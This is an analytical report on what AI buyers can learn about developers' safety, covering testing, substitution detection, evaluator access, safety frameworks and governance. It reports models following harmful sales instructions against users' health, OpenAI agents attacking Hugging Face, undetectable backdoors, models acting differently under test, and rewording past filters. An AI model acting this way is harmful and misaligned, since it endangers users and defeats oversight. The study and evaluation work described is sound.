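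OpenAI says its contracts with the department also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If so, the department accepted limits on much the same subjects from another supplier, and it may object less to the limits than to a supplier deciding when they apply. Outsiders can't settle this from OpenAI's summary, which doesn't show how the contracts define these uses or who decides whether a use breaks the rules.

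### When the buyer profits from bad advice

A company that buys access to a model often uses it to serve its own customers, who may be worse off if the model does what the company wants. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail, and tested eight models on them. In each scenario, the products that earned the seller most were also the most likely to harm the user. For example, a supplement shop's assistant might serve a customer who takes blood thinners.

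Petrova and Burden ran every scenario at five levels of commercial pressure. At the lowest level, the model's instructions contained no sales goal. At the highest, the instructions made revenue the only measure of success and forbade warnings that might make a customer hesitate. One AI model played the customer, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the conversation from 1 (the model protected the user) to 10 (it complied fully with the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. The table gives the failure rates at the highest pressure and the correlation between the seriousness of the possible harm and the model's harmful compliance.

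| Model | Failures, all areas | Failures, healthcare | Correlation with severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% | 0.19 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% | 0.29 |

None of the eight models became significantly more careful as the stakes rose, as a model with sound priorities would. Five behaved significantly worse when the possible harm was greater, and the other three showed no significant change. Grok told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged them from seeing a doctor. Gemini recommended a cleaning product after noting in its reasoning that the ingredients could produce toxic gas.

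Claude Opus 4.5 judged its own conversations as well as its rivals', which could have biased the scores in its favour. Petrova and Burden had people score 100 conversations, and the human scores agreed closely with the judge's (a correlation of 0.84). In a separate check on 450 conversations, judge models from OpenAI and Google favoured Claude models by about as much as Claude did.

The paper's numbers don't all seem consistent. It puts the number of catastrophic conversations at "over 350" in one place and 500 in another. It also reports a 504% rise in harmful compliance from a baseline average of 1.08, which would put the average score near 6.5. That is hard to reconcile with the failure rates in the table. One of the paper's worst examples, in which Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old hide a trip to Syria from his parents, came from a scenario with no sales goal, so commercial instructions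 can't explain every failure.

The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the exact rates. All the conversations were simulated and in English, and developers have since replaced many of these models. The experiment shows that some models will serve a buyer at a user's expense, and that a developer can sell to businesses without building such a model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. It did not test whether businesses prefer the more obedient models.

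### What have customers and investors rewarded?

Anthropic's sales are an early indication of how customers reacted to the incidents of July 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. These figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150% to 45% just as the incidents became public.

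The slowdown has other possible explanations, so it isn't good evidence that customers were punishing Anthropic for the incidents. Mowshowitz blames it on problems with data retention and on models that users liked less than rival models, and he mentions claims that demand dips in summer. He doesn't mention the incidents. OpenAI had also cut its prices sharply in July. In June, US Commerce Department export restrictions had led Anthropic to disable two of its models for all customers for a time, Mint reports. A company's growth also tends to slow as it gets larger.

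Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in that quarter, even though OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests that customers weren't mainly reacting to safety failures, but OpenAI's new model may have attracted more customers than the attack drove away. The figures are therefore not good evidence of whether the incidents lost either company business. A better test would follow similar customers over the same months and compare those who had learned of an incident with those who had not.

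People who say they distrust AI companies may still buy from them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 1,300% in a year, according to The New Republic. However, the American public and Anthropic's customers overlap only partly, since businesses account for many of the purchases. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also cite surveys by Bain and IBM in which firms that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. Well-run firms may do both, so this doesn't show that the investment caused the faster adoption. Papakonstantinou and colleagues advocate safety certificates, but they concede that price, convenience, speed or brand still drives many purchasing decisions.

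Investors were not deterred either. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and Adevărul reports that the price rose 17% on the first day. Anthropic's prospectus had cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do. The shares dropped from a first-day high of $115.10 to close at $97.17, then fell again the next morning, around the time Michael renewed his criticism on television. His remarks may have had little to do with that fall, since the decline had begun the day before.

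The earlier survey of 56 venture investors, 73% of whom expected responsible companies to do better, is evidence of what investors believe. Only 27% of them, about 15 people, said their firms had in-house expertise in responsible AI. Fewer than half included responsible AI in their checks before investing, according to UK Private Capital (2026). In ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, the survey's organisers concluded that investors were struggling to act on their conviction when making decisions.

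The sample probably overstates that conviction, because investors who care about responsible AI were more likely to answer. Reframe Venture, one of the organisers, had invited investors to take part through an open newsletter, when it had 50 responses and hoped for 100. Venture investors also mostly back young companies, so even an accurate survey would reveal little about the pressure on a developer the size of OpenAI.

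### Can large, regulated buyers do better?

Hospitals, banks and governments answer to regulators and can be sued when an AI system harms patients, borrowers or citizens, so they bear more of the harm than an ordinary customer does. A large contract also gives them some power to demand safeguards. In the earlier example, if such buyers bore 30 of the expected harm instead of 4, they would be willing to pay well over the safeguard's cost of 10.

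Security reports offer some support for this reply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how business customers began to require SOC 2 reports from suppliers before choosing one. In these reports, an outside accountant examines the supplier's security controls. The practice spread through supply chains without a regulator enforcing it. But these controls largely protect the customers' own data, so the customers were demanding protection for themselves.

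Market power alone doesn't make a buyer favour safeguards. The Defense Department is about as large and as closely regulated as a buyer can be, and it used its power to demand fewer limits. This case is unusual because other buyers, such as hospitals, can't declare a supplier a national security risk. Anthropic's two largest customers, which The New Republic says many believe to be SpaceX and Microsoft, should also have considerable influence. SpaceX's AI business develops the competing Grok models and has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity to Anthropic, so its interests in a negotiation may have little to do with Anthropic's safety rules.

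Regulation also leads buyers to focus on particular harms. A hospital that is liable for a wrong drug dose will bargain hard over accuracy, and a bank that must explain its lending decisions will ask for records. Neither is likely to face a claim because someone stole the developer's weights and used the model to attack a power company. A hospital that wanted stronger protection against such a theft would have to give up some other demand, perhaps a lower price or stricter handling of patients' records, to protect people who are not its patients.

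## What can a buyer find out by testing the product?

A hospital with ordinary access to a model can test a good deal before it signs a contract and keep testing afterwards. It can grade letters the model drafts, and it can ask the model real questions from its doctors about poisons and overdoses to see how often the model refuses to answer. It can also hire someone to try to talk the model into revealing another patient's record. These tests measure the product the hospital will actually use, and the hospital can run them with little help from the developer.

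The hospital's own logs record what data it sent, when and to which address, so its engineers may discover that an application is sending whole records where extracts would do. To look for signs of what the developer does with the data, the hospital could plant an invented patient in its records and ask later models about her. If a model reproduced her details, the record must have leaked somewhere, perhaps into training. If none did, the hospital would have learned little, because models don't reproduce everything they were trained on.

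### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose a model makes a serious error with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A hospital that finds no serious errors in 300 letters can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 100. With 3,000 clean trials, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000, but a software firm that sends the model a million requests a day could still face up to 1,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to ten a day, the firm would need 300,000 clean trials. At two minutes each, a doctor would need 10,000 hours to mark them.

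The bound on the error rate holds only if the trials resemble real use and don't repeat one another. Running 300 old cases ten times each gives 3,000 trials, but if the model fails mainly on unusual cases, those trials give little more information than 300 would. The markers also have to notice the errors. If they catch only half, the true bound is twice as high.

Misuse is a different problem because attackers don't choose requests at random. Even if each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. The hospital therefore can't conclude that the safeguards are strong after a few thousand failed attacks, although a few successful ones would show that they are weak.

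### Is it the advertised model?

Many buyers reach a model through another company, such as a cloud platform or a reseller. That company could save money by secretly serving a cheaper substitute. Researchers have developed tests for this that use only the returned text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a seller and as many from a trusted copy of the model, then compared them character by character. If answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do, the seller is probably serving something else.

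In simulations, a version of this test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of cases. The alterations included quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to cut computing costs. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's downloadable Llama models and found that 11 served models that differed from the versions Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove fraud, since a seller may have changed a setting or made a mistake.

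Unofficial resellers appear to be worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers and examined three closely. Their fingerprinting test asks a model set questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of 24 cases, the result did not match the advertised model. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model. The two models scored within two percentage points on a set of hard science questions, but Qwen was 11 points worse at competition mathematics. A buyer who tested only with the science questions might not have noticed the swap.

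A reseller's model can also pass an identity test and still perform badly. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the three resellers, although the fingerprints matched the right model at all three. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A hospital should therefore test both the model's identity and its performance on the hospital's own work.

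Sellers can also try to evade the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 20% of a seller's answers came from a quantised copy of the model. A seller might also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), handles mixing better. Differences in honest sellers' settings tend to shift all of a model's answers together. The method corrects for this shift, then looks for a substitute by counting the remaining answers that the real model would be unlikely to give. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It wrongly flagged honest sellers at most 6.9% of the time. In one combination, where the substitute was an earlier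 release of the same model, it never detected the swap, even with 400 requests. The company that developed the method also ran these trials, so an independent repeat would be useful.

*API-TAIL* needs a copy of the model's weights, so it can't test closed models such as Claude and GPT. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, avoid this requirement by asking a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Asking five such questions 50 times each costs less than five cents. For the four models that the paper examines most closely, including one each from Anthropic and OpenAI, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time when the reseller either served the real model or replaced it completely. A change in the reseller's settings can also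 trigger the test, which can't distinguish this from a replaced model.

Miao and colleagues compare the reseller with the developer's official service, so they have to trust the developer. A hospital that buys directly from the developer has nothing more authoritative to compare the service with. But it can save the model's answers to a set of questions when it signs the contract, then ask the same questions every month and compare the answers. Gao and colleagues also suggest using their test this way. The comparison would often show that the model had changed, but not whether the developer had tested the new version properly or whether anyone had approved it.

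Special hardware could give buyers stronger proof of which model they are using. Cai and colleagues describe processors that run a model in a sealed area and certify which weights they used. In a trial with a small model, this reduced total output under heavy load by less than 3%. But the seller has to agree to install and use the hardware, and the certificate would cover only which model ran, not how the developer decided to release it.

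### What does good behaviour say about the company?

The hospital's letters read the same whether or not the developer followed its safety framework, and more testing doesn't change that. If a careful developer and a careless one sold exactly the same model, the hospital would get the same range of answers to every question from both.

Real developers' models differ, and a company that is careless about security may also be careless about wrong answers. A model's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of good governance. It is weak because a developer has commercial reasons to fix the faults customers notice even if it neglects everything else.

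A buyer can learn more from a model's bad behaviour than from its good behaviour. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that its filters will block instructions for making a nerve agent, and a buyer gets past them by rewording the request. The buyer then knows that the safeguard doesn't work as described, but not whether the developer skipped a test, ran a poor one, or knew about the weakness and released the model anyway.

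Customers can't test unreleased models, including any that a developer uses only internally. No customer could have watched the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, either.

Even after releasing a model, a developer could hide some of its behavior from every customer. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can add a hidden trigger, called a backdoor, that changes its answers and that no feasible amount of querying would reveal.

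Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that evaluators worry about this. The hospital has a small advantage here because its old cases closely resemble the model's daily work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results hold outside the settings tested. But he thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

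### What would deeper access add?

Specialist evaluators can sometimes examine a model more closely than customers can. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for giving evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, and even the lowest gives evaluators more than a customer gets.

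| Access | What the tester can use | What the tester may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | The released model, with its filters on and a limit on requests | Abilities that the filters hide |
| Access Level 1 (query-only) | Versions without safety training, with filters off, and the model's written reasoning | Abilities that the tester's prompts don't bring out, and backdoors |
| Access Level 2 (partial access to internals) | Also further training on the tester's own data, and the probabilities behind each word | Behaviour that shows up only in the model's internal calculations |
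| Access Level 3 (full access to internals) | Also the model's internal calculations, which the tester can view and change | Probably the least, though outside evaluators had not yet tried this on closed models |

The last column covers false negatives, which are dangers that the tester misses. A query-only tester has to guess which prompts might bring out a dangerous ability, and can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Further training can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts don't. Full access lets the tester search inside the model for signs of a hidden ability. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't simply replace another. For example, a backdoor would be very hard to find by querying, even if the tester had all the training data.

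Testers can also overestimate the danger. If they can only query the model and have little time, they may be unable to repeat a surprising result or see the developer's own test results. More time and information reduce these false positives. Access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word also helps, because testers can measure how likely a dangerous answer is instead of estimating it from a few samples.

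Deeper access can create its own false positives. If a tester trains a model further on chemistry and it then gives better instructions for making a poison, the training may have added knowledge the model lacked. A tester who alters the model's internal calculations may also produce behaviour that no customer could cause. Such results are relevant to what a thief could do with the weights, but they may exaggerate the danger of the product the hospital buys.

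The evidence for full access comes mainly from downloadable models, which researchers can already examine completely. Developers of closed models have reason to be cautious, since a tester with that much access might reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think secure computers and legal agreements can probably control this risk. They consider it clearly feasible for developers to provide Access Level 2 today.

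Access is of limited use if testers don't have enough time. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release but got four. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work. According to Palisade Research, another evaluator, outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

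A developer may also change the model between its evaluation and its release, so a hospital that reads a favourable report can't be sure that it describes the version on sale. Adapting the substitution tests could partly solve this problem. An evaluator could publish the tested version's pattern of choices on a set of simple questions, and buyers could ask the released version the same questions. A mismatch would give the hospital something specific to ask the developer about, though it wouldn't prove that the model was different, because new filters or settings could also cause one.

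## What do a developer's published documents show?

The hospital can also read what its supplier publishes. Leading developers issue a safety framework and, with each major model, a system card that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports. Company charters and board rules set out who can overrule management. These documents cover decisions that a buyer can't check by testing the product, but the developer writes nearly all of them, so each is better evidence for some claims than for others.

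### What each document can prove

A safety framework is good evidence that a rule exists. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and a few jurisdictions now require them. But a published rule can be vague. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the leading frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. If a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model gives significant help to someone making a weapon, the developer still decides how much help is significant.

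A framework can't show that the developer follows it, which is why *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that outsiders check. Developers sometimes report their own lapses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) records that in October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under its framework and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. The admission is more believable than a claim of perfect compliance because it didn't benefit the company, but readers can't tell whether it covered every lapse. Anthropic then extended the testing interval it had missed from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

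A system card gives some evidence of whether the developer followed its rules for one model. It lists tests and results and usually states whether the model crossed a threshold. However, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies often disclosed too little about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. None of the 13 companies it examined adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

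Even a detailed card may depend on the developer's subjective judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the company's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A reader learns Anthropic's conclusion and some of its reasons, but has to trust the judgment of the company that wanted to sell the model.

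Risk reports come closest to showing whether safeguards are adequate, because they set out an argument that a specialist can dispute. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, with an estimate of the overall risk and the company's reasons for continuing. The reports cover every model on public release. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they cover internal models only if Anthropic decides that these add significant risk. Anthropic also decides what to redact, but many of its staff can read the full version and report violations anonymously. This makes a deliberate falsehood risky, but staff won't catch a mistaken assumption that they share.

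A charter is good evidence that a power exists. It is also better evidence than a voluntary framework that the power will last, because changing a charter usually takes a vote of directors and shareholders, while a company can rewrite a framework much more easily. But a charter shows almost nothing about whether anyone uses the power. A committee with the right to stop a release may go years without using it, either because every release was sound or because its members didn't want to confront the chief executive.

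### When should a buyer distrust silence?

Buyers can also learn from what a developer leaves out. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller doesn't disclose.

In a simple model, developers' security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free, and the hospital pays in proportion to the score it expects. If every developer kept quiet, the hospital would assume 50, so developers above 50 would do better by publishing. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. Each round of publishing would lower the score the hospital expects from silent developers, until every developer with a score above 0 had published without any law requiring it.

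The argument fails if a developer with a score of 20 can claim 90 as easily as a developer that earned it, because the hospital then learns nothing from the claim and goes back to assuming 50. A hospital can verify that a framework exists, but not that a release committee read the test results before it voted. Legal penalties for false claims help only if someone can discover that a claim is false.

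Disclosure may also put a developer at a disadvantage. If the disadvantage is equivalent to losing 10 points, every developer below 20 stays silent, and if it is equivalent to losing 30, every developer below 60 does. Details of how a developer guards its models' weights could help a thief, so even a careful developer has a reason to withhold them.

A silent developer may also have nothing definite to report. If half of developers have no score, and the hospital can't tell which, it should value a silent developer at about 41. Any developer that knows its score is below 41 can then stay silent and be valued above its score. Anthropic has described a real case in which test results were not definite. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high. A long laboratory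 trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

Finally, buyers have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they correctly predicted how the other player would react. Many of the other players trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback, which buyers of AI seldom get. In the hospital example, suppose half of all buyers took silence to mean a score of 50, and developers earned the average of what buyers would pay. Every developer scoring below 33 could then profit from silence, even if disclosure were free and impossible to fake.

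A hospital should therefore consider what kind of information a developer has left out. A developer could easily reveal whether an outside team tested a model and for how many days, and the team could confirm it, so omitting this is a bad sign. Omitting the layout of its security systems is much weaker evidence of a problem.

### What the scorecards measure

Few buyers have time to read all these documents, but several groups use them to score developers. In Wan and colleagues' index, companies can earn up to 100 points for disclosing particular facts, from the sources of training data to the rules for users. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the evidence for the other six. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored highest that year with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored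 lowest with 14 each.

Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which revised many of its questions and added companies in 2025. But individual companies' scores also fell in a year, Meta's by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

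Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* provides weak evidence that some customers reward openness. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored well above the other nine. The gap was widest for the inputs to a model, such as data and computing power, where the four earned around five times as many points on average. Four companies are a small sample, though, and information about inputs doesn't show how companies make release decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

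The Future of Life Institute's index covers safety governance more directly. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered public evidence on 37 topics and sent nine companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, weighting the topics as they saw fit. The table compares the overall scores (4.0 is an A and 1.0 a D) with those from a year earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It also gives the 2026 grades for the two areas most relevant here.

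| Developer | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B− | B |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D | F |
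| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the seven companies in both editions improved, although the topics changed somewhat and OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after December 2025. The reviewers also found that, over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. A company's average over 37 topics can rise even when it drops the pledge that a particular buyer cared about most.

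The four companies that didn't return the survey, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, also have the four lowest scores. This fits the theory that silence signals bad news, but the survey answers were part of the evidence, so not responding also lowered the grades directly. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, objected that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute's choice of topics reflects its campaigning on AI risk, although the outside experts set the grades.

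In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no items and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%.

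Companies scored worst on the promise to protect unreleased model weights. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study measured public evidence of compliance, so a zero doesn't mean that a company broke the promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have good reason to keep security practices secret. Some signatories also do little model development.

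One commitment from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not kept it, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect a breach of that promise, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them.

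The scorecards rank the same companies differently. IBM led the transparency index but scored zero on protecting model weights in the White House study. OpenAI led the White House study but fell to the middle of the transparency index. The studies cover different years and measure different things, so a company that advertises its rank in one may be weak on what a buyer cares about.

None of these ratings can detect a false statement that nobody has exposed. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their weights. It also struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. If two developers published identical frameworks and system cards, but one skipped half the tests it described, both would receive the same grade. Companies can also score higher by putting more effort into paperwork. Wan and colleagues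 found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under its "if-then" rules, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards. The policy stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

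The promise had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

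Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. It lists what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists what it recommends for the whole industry. The first list includes keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Protecting model weights from theft by foreign governments moved to the second list. Anthropic also began publishing a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as binding, alongside the risk reports.

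In Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026), the company gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds proved ambiguous. A model could come close to one without anyone being able to show that it had crossed, so the thresholds did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and their priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- No company might be able to meet the later requirements alone. Anthropic cited a study by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

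Anthropic also argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would no longer be able to do safety research. The old policy could also have limited what buyers learned, because it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. Such a declaration could have forced a pause.

Critics objected first to the loss of restraint. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have alarmed the public and governments, while a report that admits high risk but justifies the release will attract less notice. They are less worried than others because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, accused developers generally of planning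 to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy doesn't go that far. A revision in April 2026 made clear that the company remains free to pause, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

A second complaint concerns trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise it. He accepted that people had easily come to see the policy as a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on that piece recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

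The change may also weaken other companies' promises, since many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated too. They may not have been following Anthropic, but their retreat is evidence against the hope that competition would keep strengthening promises. However, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to trying to match a rival's better safeguards if the costs are comparable.

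Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to a more favourable view. They would rather Anthropic admitted its limits than left a promise in place that it wouldn't honour, and they value the risk reports, particularly for internal models. But they also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

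The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a rule. A strict rule restrains a developer that reports honestly, but it also gives the developer a reason to understate the danger. Under a looser rule, the developer loses less by being honest, so the hospital has somewhat more reason to believe a report of low risk, but less reason to expect that a report of high risk would stop a launch.

The episode also shows that a buyer can learn little from a framework about how it will later change. The pledge required little of Anthropic while the higher thresholds were far off, and the company withdrew it before reaching them. A hospital that had signed a three-year contract in September 2023 would have seen eight versions of the policy by the end of May 2026. It could have read every one, because Anthropic keeps the old versions online, but the policy gave it no right to object to the changes.

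### Who can overrule management?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given people outside management some power over safety decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can generally elect most of the company's board, gained another role in version 3.0. If Anthropic wants to proceed partly because a model would add little to the danger that competitors already create, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. In April 2026, Anthropic also promised the trust regular briefings and let it request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

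The trust's right to elect directors is likely to last longer than its role in risk reports. The right is part of the company's legal structure, while the role comes from a policy that Anthropic revised three times in the three months after the rewrite. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A buyer relying on the trust would need to check whether the listed company's charter keeps that provision.

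The trust has used its power to choose directors. In May 2025, for example, it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Such appointments are evidence that the trust functions, but not that the directors it chooses would stop a profitable release.

At OpenAI, the corresponding body is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. On paper, this gives the committee more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trust has. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer at meetings of the company's board.

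OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for its o1 model before launch. But in November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential.

The committee is separate from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises management on safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override that group. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

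A committee that has never blocked a release may still be effective, because managers may fix problems in advance to avoid a refusal. Buyers could judge better if developers published each year how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed or changed, and how many days it had to read the evidence. These figures wouldn't help a thief or a competitor and would take almost no work to produce, so a buyer has good reason to be suspicious if a developer refuses to provide them.

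## What do certificates and security reports show?

A corporate buyer can also ask for evidence from accountants and certifiers who have examined part of the developer from the inside. The hospital's purchasing department may refuse to sign a contract without it. Most of this evidence is about how the developer protects customers' data, and the documents tend to reach the hospital in the same order.

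### From questionnaire to contract

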